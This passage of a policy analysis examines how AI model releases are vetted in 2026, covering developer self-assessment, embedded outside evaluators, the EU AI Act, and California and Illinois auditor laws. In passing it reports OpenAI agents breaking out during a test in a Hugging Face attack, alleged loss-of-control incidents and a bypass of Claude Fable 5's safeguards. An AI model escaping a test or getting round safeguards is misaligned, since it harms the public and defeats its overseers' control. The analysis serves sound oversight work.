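Most of what the public knows about the decision comes from interviews. OpenAI hasn't explained what standard the model had to meet or how far short it fell, so outsiders can't tell whether a slightly better model would pass or whether the standard will be the same next time.

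Anthropic, which launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September, decided that the model had reached one of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the next. OpenAI could support its finding on Astra by producing a working attack, but a finding that a model has not reached a threshold depends on how hard the testers looked and whether they got the model's best performance.

Nobody can run the most informative experiment, which would be to see whether someone could make a weapon with the model's help. Testers rely on substitutes, such as written questions and experts' opinions of the answers. Two honest experts could look at the same results and disagree about whether the model was above the threshold. Anthropic had a reason to prefer a finding that it was below, because a finding that it was above would have called for stronger safeguards.

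Anthropic's work in this area gets a limited outside check. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the risk report that Anthropic published in August, a month before it launched Opus 5.5. But SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

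### Who stopped Claude Fable 5

The US government has stopped one frontier release. On June 12, 2026, days after launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

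Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department used national security export controls. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans. The government forced the suspension, but Anthropic carried it out and applied it more widely than the order required.

The government was apparently worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards on some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the order as the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. Fable 5 was available again by mid-July.

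The order shows that the United States can stop a release within hours. But export controls govern who may receive a technology, not whether it is safe. If a model is dangerous because people can get around its safeguards, American criminals can get around them too. Without a published finding, outsiders couldn't tell whether the government was right, and other developers couldn't learn what to fix before their own releases.

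### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from another nonprofit. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organization is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses.

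The researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledge in their report that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the work used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

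There is little sign that the free credits made the investigators lenient, since credits are not a fee and the investigators published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. Depending on the developer is still a problem. A small nonprofit may be unable to afford a second investigation on this scale without the company's support, and investigators who use a developer's own model to look for misbehavior may miss whatever that model tends to overlook.

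### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company and give them access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same at his company. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that also called for outside evaluators.

Reuters reports that both companies had wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open during the negotiations, and on October 15 it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. OpenAI announced its first four agreements on November 16.

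| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to an employee's access; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto publication |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they may talk to |
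| OpenAI: METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Anthropic's arrangement is much closer to the pledge. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, but it may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison makes METR look more independent than it is, because bank examiners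 work for a regulator that the bank can't replace, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

OpenAI's evaluators can't read its internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, one of the evaluators, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer worried about a release would therefore have good reason to stay silent. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

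OpenAI's firing of three employees in October makes others less likely to speak openly to outside evaluators. The company said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees now have to guess what they may safely tell an evaluator. Congress tried to remove that doubt at Boeing by protecting unit members' right to talk to the FAA.

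None of OpenAI's four assessments examines whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out. The evaluators can study the evidence behind a release but cannot yet see how OpenAI uses it. Transluce hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, when it would also learn how test results affect release decisions.

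The companies also choose their evaluators, as polluting plants did in Gujarat, and sometimes pay them. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture for evaluation work, although the two already run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR and the other nonprofits may be less tempted by money, but they still need access, which a company can give to another evaluator next year.

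### Restraint, and rules that change

The 2026 record is better than conflicts of interest alone would suggest. OpenAI gave its own model the most alarming label, restricted it, and then shelved the next one. In the economists' terms, OpenAI's bias toward release was at least small enough that bad test results could change its decision.

But OpenAI made these decisions in the months after the Hugging Face incident, while regulators, journalists and customers were watching. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". *Sept 2026 update* (2026), from the advocacy group Not For Private Gain, says that OpenAI had also made commitments to state attorneys general about safety decisions when it restructured. A company that expects to pay for a disaster has reason to be careful,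 whatever its framework requires. OpenAI's restraint in those months is therefore weaker evidence of how it would act once the attention faded, or if a competitor were about to overtake it.

Outsiders also see a biased sample of decisions. A company that withholds a dangerous model can announce the decision and take credit for it. If it narrowly decides to release one, its system card may not show how close the decision was.

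A company can loosen its own safety rules, as Anthropic did. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it had a model at the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, Obsolete found that the company had dropped part of this promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. The current policy no longer included the detailed warning signs promised in 2023.

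In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

There is a reasonable case for this. If one careful company pauses and the others don't, the most capable model may come from a less careful one. Frameworks from 2023 also contain guesses about models that nobody had built yet, and it would be foolish to keep a rule that proved useless. But the original pledge mattered most when it would be hardest to keep, which is during a close race. An American carmaker whose brakes miss the 70-meter limit can ask NHTSA to change the standard, but it can't change the standard on its own and then certify the car.

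## The EU AI Act: self-assessment with a regulator behind it

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has two sets of rules for releasing AI. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, use notified bodies, as European product law does. The rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models, require no certificate. Under both, the company that develops the product, which the Act calls the provider, usually judges its own work, and public authorities can step in later.

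### Who assesses a high-risk system

*Article 43* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, sets different rules on who certifies biometrics, other sensitive uses and AI inside regulated products.

| Kind of system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as face recognition, if the provider has fully applied recognized standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
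| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Other uses on the Act's list, such as hiring, credit scoring and grading exams | The provider |
| AI inside products with their own EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever that law requires |

A provider that assesses itself follows Annex VI of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces. The provider verifies that its quality system meets the Act's requirements and examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets them too. It also checks that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. Nobody outside the company has to see the documentation before the system goes on sale.

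Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality system and the documentation instead. It can see the training and test data and demand more tests, and it must run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model. These duties are much stronger than those TÜV Rheinland had when it certified PIP's breast implants.

For biometrics, the outside check becomes optional once complete standards exist and the provider applies them. This makes sense if the standards are as precise as the one for car brakes, but less sense if they mainly list procedures for the provider to follow and document. When a system that needs assessment under Annex VII is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

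AI inside a regulated product follows the procedure for that product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, clarifies that adding AI doesn't by itself oblige a manufacturer to hire a notified body. If the law governing the product lets the manufacturer self-certify by applying recognized standards, it can still do so, as long as it also applies standards covering all the AI requirements.

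The Omnibus also introduced delegation in the strict sense for a small group of systems. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces much of the Act, is now responsible for outside assessments of some high-risk systems that run on the provider's own general-purpose model or belong to a very large online platform. It must delegate the work to notified bodies, which act on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can immediately withdraw the task from a body that does it badly. The provider pays the notified body but applies to the Commission, so it apparently can't choose a lenient one. This will probably cover little beyond biometrics, because most other systems on the list need no outside assessment.

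### Why the Act relies on self-assessment

The legislators explained in the Act's preamble that they were limiting outside certification, at least at first, because professional certifiers had experience with product safety but AI posed different risks. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission had also said that the field was very innovative and that expertise in auditing it was only starting to accumulate. The Commission can later extend notified-body assessment to the other listed uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

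This argument is fair, because Europe's medical device rules and the Pentagon's cybersecurity program both required outside certification before there were enough certifiers to provide it.

Consumer groups objected that self-assessment lets a company interpret vague requirements when it profits from a favorable reading. For example, a provider of credit-scoring software has to judge whether its remaining risks are "acceptable". If the software wrongly rejects an extra 3% of applicants from one ethnic group, the provider decides whether that is acceptable, and loses sales if it says no. Self-certification of American cars depends on crashes and complaints to reveal defects, but unfair credit rejections are harder to detect because they look much like fair ones and the applicants rarely learn why they were rejected.

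A provider can also decide that a system on the list isn't high-risk. The provider has to write down its reasons before the sale and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the reasons. The Omnibus kept the registration requirement but reduced the information providers have to submit.

These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, for the listed uses and a year later for AI inside regulated products. The Omnibus moved these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, because the standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems on sale before the new dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Product certifiers that want to keep assessing AI must apply for a new designation by January 28, 2028. That leaves about six months before the product rules start, which may be tight given how slowly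 the EU designated certifiers for medical devices.

### General-purpose models: a report instead of a certificate

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the model secure. The provider doesn't need anyone's approval to release the model.

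A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail on how to comply. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports that Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

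Signatories must send the AI Office a model report by the time they release the model. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. A company acting in good faith may send an interim report and the full one up to 15 business days later, so the AI Office may not have the complete evidence until three weeks after release.

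The Code requires tests by qualified independent evaluators in addition to the company's own, with two exceptions. A company can skip the independent tests if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still couldn't appoint a qualified evaluator. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

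The exception for similar models spares companies from repeating outside tests after every small update. But the company makes the comparison, and it can benefit from presenting a new model as a version of a familiar one, as Boeing benefited from presenting MCAS that way. The comparison may also depend on the test. OpenAI's and the British government's tests ranked GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor in opposite orders. Astra's stronger hacking abilities would probably have ruled out the exception anyway, but smaller differences between models will be easier to dispute.

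The exception for developers who can't find an evaluator avoids the bottleneck that Europe created for medical devices. A shortage of evaluators doesn't delay the release, but it means some models will be released without the outside check.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and other information from a provider under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider has to give access to the model in either case.

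Under Article 93 the Commission can require a provider to comply with the Act, and to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict a model's availability or order the provider to withdraw or recall it.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, for example, for refusing access to a model.

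The power to evaluate a model could matter most, because a regulator that runs its own tests doesn't have to rely on the developer's account, whereas the FAA relied on Boeing's for the 737 MAX. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments for this purpose and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them.

### What it has done so far

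The Commission sent its first information requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24 and adds that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29 and describes two groups of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

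The Commission was still reviewing replies in October, Arab 48 reports. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had replaced their best models with Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, respectively. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents. The Commission had not yet announced a fine, restriction or completed evaluation of a model, though four months is a short time for a new regulator.

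The Hugging Face attack also exposed a gap in the law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that it was unclear whether the Act could be enforced in this case, because the OpenAI agents broke out during a test and the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. A developer can therefore cause serious harm with a model before the rules about releasing it clearly apply.

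The AI Office also has few people for this work. The unit that supervises the most powerful models has an estimated 35 to 40 or so staff. tportal, drawing on Politico, counts 37 officials and reports that the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* puts the whole AI Office at about 145 staff and reports that supervising the most powerful models would probably take more than 150 people. It attributes the slow recruitment largely to EU salaries, which can't compete with those at AI companies.

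If ten developers each released four such models a year, the unit's 37 people would have less than one person-year of staff time for each model, even if nobody dealt with incidents or wrote guidance. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes outside help from a panel of 60 independent scientists and a lead scientific adviser from the University of Oxford. The Commission can also hire experts for particular evaluations.

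### Can intervention replace approval?

According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models before release. The notification rule should alert it to a large model early, but the developer can release the model while the Commission is still asking questions.

Under this arrangement, a model with unclear safety evidence stays on sale until the Commission can justify a restriction. If the developer needed approval first, unconvincing tests would keep the model off the market. Tests for biological weapons risk are often inconclusive, so this difference could decide many of the hardest cases.

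Late intervention can still prevent most of the harm when a model runs on the developer's own servers. The developer can add safeguards, limit access or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. Suppose misuse of a flawed model would do the same harm every week for two years. If the Commission gets the model withdrawn after four weeks, it prevents 96% of the harm. Car recalls work in much the same way, but they are a poor example to follow if someone could use the model in those four weeks to prepare a biological attack.

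Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with enough computing power can run it. The Commission could order the developer to take down the download page and could act against companies that offer the model in Europe, but it couldn't retrieve copies people had already downloaded. Users can remove many safeguards with some further training, and nobody can force them to install a corrected version. Withdrawing a dangerous model after four weeks would prevent very little of the harm from those copies, so intervention after release can't replace approval before it.

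The Act applies the same basic duties to both kinds of release. An open license doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk, as Arab 48 points out, but it doesn't trigger a prior review either. Under the Omnibus's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, regulators are to consider the release strategy, including open-source release, when they judge how much a provider must do to correct misuse. It would be unfair to demand corrections that a provider can't make, but a provider shouldn't be able to reduce its later duties by choosing an irreversible release.

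Fines only partly fill the gap. A developer with a turnover of €1 billion risks at most €30 million under Article 101, however much harm its model does. A developer with no business in Europe may not expect to pay at all.

There are good arguments against requiring approval for all published weights. When weights are published, outside researchers can study the model closely, and hospitals or banks can run it without sending data to the developer. Many of these models are no more dangerous than ones people have already downloaded, so reviewing them would achieve little. A European approval rule would also do little to stop Europeans from downloading weights published by a foreign developer that ignored it. These are reasons to require approval only for models that clearly go beyond what is already public, and to seek agreement with other countries.

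A developer could also offer a new model on its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights. The British result on Astra's supply-chain attacks became public 25 days after the model's release, early enough to influence a decision on whether to publish. But ordinary use of a hosted model wouldn't show what the model can do once users remove its safeguards. The Commission or its experts would have to test a version without safeguards before anyone could download the model.

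## The United States: licensed auditors and proposals for government review

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, and the states have acted first. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. In 2026 Illinois and California turned to auditors, who could check whether developers follow their frameworks. Neither state requires an audit before a model is released. Some federal proposals go further, and they differ mainly in who could stop a release and what happens to the model while a decision is pending.

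### California regulates the auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier, in which the state designates some auditors as "independent verification organizations" (verifiers).

The register covers anyone who audits the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer or conduct such an audit without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To register, an auditor must supply its contact details, any certifications, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and its standard procedure. The state's Government Operations Agency runs the register and can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, but the law doesn't require it to test an auditor's competence before registration.

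The independence rules are more demanding. An auditor can't take on a company if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's judgment. It also can't audit its own earlier work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from going to work for the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bans job negotiations only during the audit, so they can begin as soon as it ends.

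The auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. The report must list deficiencies and describe anything the auditor couldn't examine. So if a developer let its auditor speak only to approved staff, as OpenAI does with Apollo, the auditor would have to record any material gap this left in the evidence.

To become a designated verifier under SB 813, an auditor must show expertise in assessing AI model risks and explain its methods. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to write the detailed criteria with help from working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or dropping a verifier, for example over a conflict of interest or a lapse in its own cybersecurity. Each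 verifier reports yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

Under the law, no developer has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate a model in California. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a voluntary framework in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

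Even a careful compliance audit might reveal little about whether a model is safe, because SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework. An auditor would largely be comparing a company's conduct with its own promises. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development in February 2026, and an auditor in March could have found the company fully compliant with the policy that remained. TÜV Rheinland's audits of PIP had a related weakness, since they never tested an implant.

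### Who chooses the auditor

Neither California law specifies who chooses the auditor, so in practice the developer does. Both let the developer pay the auditor. SB 813 limits the fee to reasonable market rates and forbids payment that depends on the result, while AB 1405 allows "reasonable compensation".

A ban on success fees removes the crudest incentive to pass a client, but auditors still risk being replaced the next year if a developer is unhappy with them. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more honestly once plants could no longer choose them and someone re-measured their results. California adopted neither change. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them.

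| Law or proposal | Is an audit required? | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who sees the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | No | In practice, the developer | The developer may pay a reasonable fee | The developer |
| California SB 813 | No | In practice, the developer | The developer may pay market rates, whatever the result | The law sets no rule for individual assessments |
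| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | Presumably the developer | State officials; the public gets a summary and a redacted report |
| California's November recommendations | Yes | Possibly the state | The developer | State regulators, without redactions |

### What an audit is worth in court

A developer might hire an auditor voluntarily if it expected the audit to help in a lawsuit. Under an early version of California's SB 813, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim would have had to rebut that presumption.

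The final law drops both the certificates and the presumption. An audit that follows a standard identified under the law is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI model. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

The change was probably an improvement. Under the first version, a developer would have had good reason to shop for a lenient certifier, because a certificate from any licensed body would have given the same protection. The presumption would also have weakened liability, which can push firms beyond a minimum standard. When an audit only counts as evidence, a thorough one may persuade a jury that the developer was careful, but a report listing deficiencies the developer ignored could be very damaging.

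That second possibility may also put developers off audits, much as the False Claims Act can discourage defense contractors from checking their own security.

### Illinois requires a yearly audit

An earlier version of California's SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors removed the requirement in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Illinois became the first state to require such audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

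From January 1, 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026)). The developer therefore picks the auditor. According to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer and checks whether the company follows its own safety framework. An audit summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days and sent to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

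Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from disclosure to verification. A developer that breaks a promise in its framework now risks having an outside auditor say so publicly, which might matter more than the fine. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The smallest company the audit rule covers, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in $1 million in about 18 hours.

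A yearly audit also fits poorly with how often developers release models. OpenAI planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra about a month later. A model could go on sale in January and be replaced by summer, before the auditor arrived in December. The audit could still find that the company had skipped promised tests, and the company might then behave better the following year, but the finding would come too late to affect the January release.

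### Faster deadlines and on-site verifiers

Nine days after signing the California laws, Newsom issued executive order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The agency must publish its criteria for verifiers by May 1, 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 required. It must complete key work on the register by December 1, 2027, more than a year early, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

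California is preparing auditors before it requires anyone to use them, unlike Europe with medical devices or the Pentagon with cybersecurity. But firms may not train auditors for a service that nobody has to buy. Illinois may help, because its first compulsory audits start a month after California's register should open.

The order also asked experts to consider stronger measures, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Frontier developers might have to host a designated verifier on site for regular audits, have their safety filings verified, report incidents in which they lost control of a model, and build an emergency shutoff, or "kill switch", that a verifier would continually test. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that the order itself imposed none of these measures.

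An on-site verifier could see problems while a company still had time to delay a release, which a yearly audit often can't. Anthropic already lets METR work inside the company, but Anthropic can end that arrangement. A legal requirement would make a verifier's presence permanent, though a company that could choose its verifier would keep much of its influence over them.

In mid-November, the experts recommended that the state license verifiers and revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence or lack technical skill. They also asked the state to consider assigning evaluations itself instead of letting AI companies hire their auditors (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). State assignment would adopt one part of the Gujarat reform, but the published accounts of the plan don't mention repeating a random sample of the evaluations.

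The state would set standards for safety, security and transparency, and licensed verifiers would turn them into tests. Verifiers would assess models throughout development and send the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026). This would address the biggest gap in the present system, because auditors could measure every developer against a standard that the developer hadn't written.

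Testing against a state standard is only as good as the standard, and the agency would have to write one for a technology with hardly any agreed tests. If verifiers each devised their own tests, a model might pass with one and fail with another. It would then be even more important for the state to assign verifiers to developers, since developers would soon learn which verifier had the easiest test.

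None of this is law yet. Newsom said on November 23 that his administration had drafted legislation, and he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). That looks unlikely, because all unfinished bills lapsed on November 30 and the new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on December 7 and then recess until January 4, according to the legislative expert Chris Micheli in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026).

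The decision will probably fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office on January 4 and has promised "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". McNerney has proposed mandatory safety evaluations, and another state senator, Josh Becker, has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development. On December 1 Newsom said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could start preparing for laws that might pass in the following few months (CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026)).

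### What the federal government has set up

The federal executive branch has relied on voluntary arrangements. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, and explicitly creates no licensing requirement. A developer can decline to give access, or release a model despite government testers' concerns, without violating the order.

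Early access can still be valuable, because a government tester that had results like the British ones on Astra before a release could at least ask the developer for stronger safeguards, and the developer might find it awkward to refuse. But a developer that expects embarrassing results has the most reason to withhold its model, so a voluntary program may miss the models that most need testing.

On September 29 six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is a voluntary promise to the president, and nobody can enforce it in court. Illinois, by contrast, will require audits by law from 2028.

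The government has more power than these documents suggest. Ten days after the June order disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls against Claude Fable 5. The United States could therefore interrupt a release after the fact, although it had no compulsory safety review beforehand. A developer might reasonably prefer a review with known rules and a deadline to the risk of such an interruption.

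### Who could stop a release

The main federal proposals would replace this with something more regular, but they put the decision in very different hands.

| Proposal | Who could hold back or stop a model? | What happens before a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) would review it for 30 days, plus another 30 | The model waits, but the developer may release it if the review isn't finished in time |
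| Anthropic's draft | A court; registered evaluators would do the testing | The developer can go ahead until a court blocks the model |
| Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter framework | The federal government, by withholding approval | The developer waits for approval |
| California's November recommendations, for comparison | State officials, by emergency order | The model stays available until an order, then stays off while a court reviews it |

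The FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, combines audits with emergency orders. Like California's recommendations, it leaves routine checks to auditors and reserves government intervention for urgent cases.

Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by early December. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, thinks Congress doesn't yet have the votes to override a presidential veto of rules as strong as California's (Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*). He is campaigning for California's plan, so he has a reason to stress that Congress is slow, but Congress does have little time left. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes in January lapses and must be reintroduced.

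### Government testers or private ones

Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances for this work. If he is right, the government has to do the most sensitive reviews itself, which is the main argument for a bill like the American AI Security Act.

His point about clearances has merit. To judge whether a model's answers would help someone build a biological weapon, a tester may need to compare them with classified information, which a developer's staff may not be allowed to see either. For such risks, the government knows more than the developer about how dangerous an answer is, which partly reverses the usual information asymmetry.

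Capacity is a weaker argument for government review, since the government has to recruit from the same few experts, usually at lower salaries. The EU's AI Office is struggling to hire them. Private testers could also obtain security clearances. The Cyber AB's experience with government background checks suggests that this would take months, but the delay wouldn't be a permanent obstacle.

The NSA is an obvious choice to review models' hacking abilities, because it already breaks into computer systems and defends them. It is less clearly suited to judging biological risks or whether a model ignores its instructions. It might also have a conflict of interest, because an agency that uses software flaws for spying could be tempted to keep quiet about the flaws a new model finds, or to value abilities that a civilian regulator would want restricted.

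Anthropic's draft relies on registered evaluators, so several organizations could specialize and the government wouldn't need to build a large testing staff. Registration alone wouldn't make the evaluators independent, as California's laws illustrate. The important details are who assigns them, whether anyone repeats their tests, and whether they can publish a result that the developer dislikes.

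### What happens when the reviewer is late

If a review is unfinished, the model can be released under the American AI Security Act, but an approval system such as Jayapal's would ordinarily keep it off the market. This difference may matter more than the choice of agency, because a new reviewer will probably be short of staff.

Suppose developers submit 40 models a year and each review takes one team 60 days. The reviewer needs about seven teams to keep up. With three, it can complete 18 reviews a year. If developers can release models whose reviews are unfinished, the other 22 go on sale with an incomplete check or none. If each model needs approval before release, those 22 join a queue, and an application submitted at the end of the first year would wait more than a year for its turn.

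Automatic release protects developers from a slow agency but gives the public little protection if the agency is overwhelmed. It also gives developers a reason to answer the agency's questions slowly, unless the review clock stops while the agency waits. Required approval protects the public from unreviewed models, but the queue would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones. Political pressure to clear the queue could then become intense, as it did in Europe with medical devices.

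Industry's objection to delay has some merit even when reviews finish on time. A 60-day review of each Astra model would have taken longer than the planned gap between releases. A developer would have to release fewer, larger updates or persuade the government that a new version didn't need its own review. The second option would recreate the incentive that Boeing had with MCAS.

Still, a developer can run part of such a review alongside its own final tests. A 60-day review that overlapped with a month of internal testing would delay the release by only about a month. The delay would also hurt each developer less if its American competitors faced the same wait, though it would help any foreign company that didn't.

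### Whether a judge should decide first

Anthropic's draft would require a court order to block a model, whereas California's recommendations would let officials issue an order first and defend it afterwards. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of the model, and they would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. Saxena reports that the power would apply when the developer can't or won't contain the danger itself.

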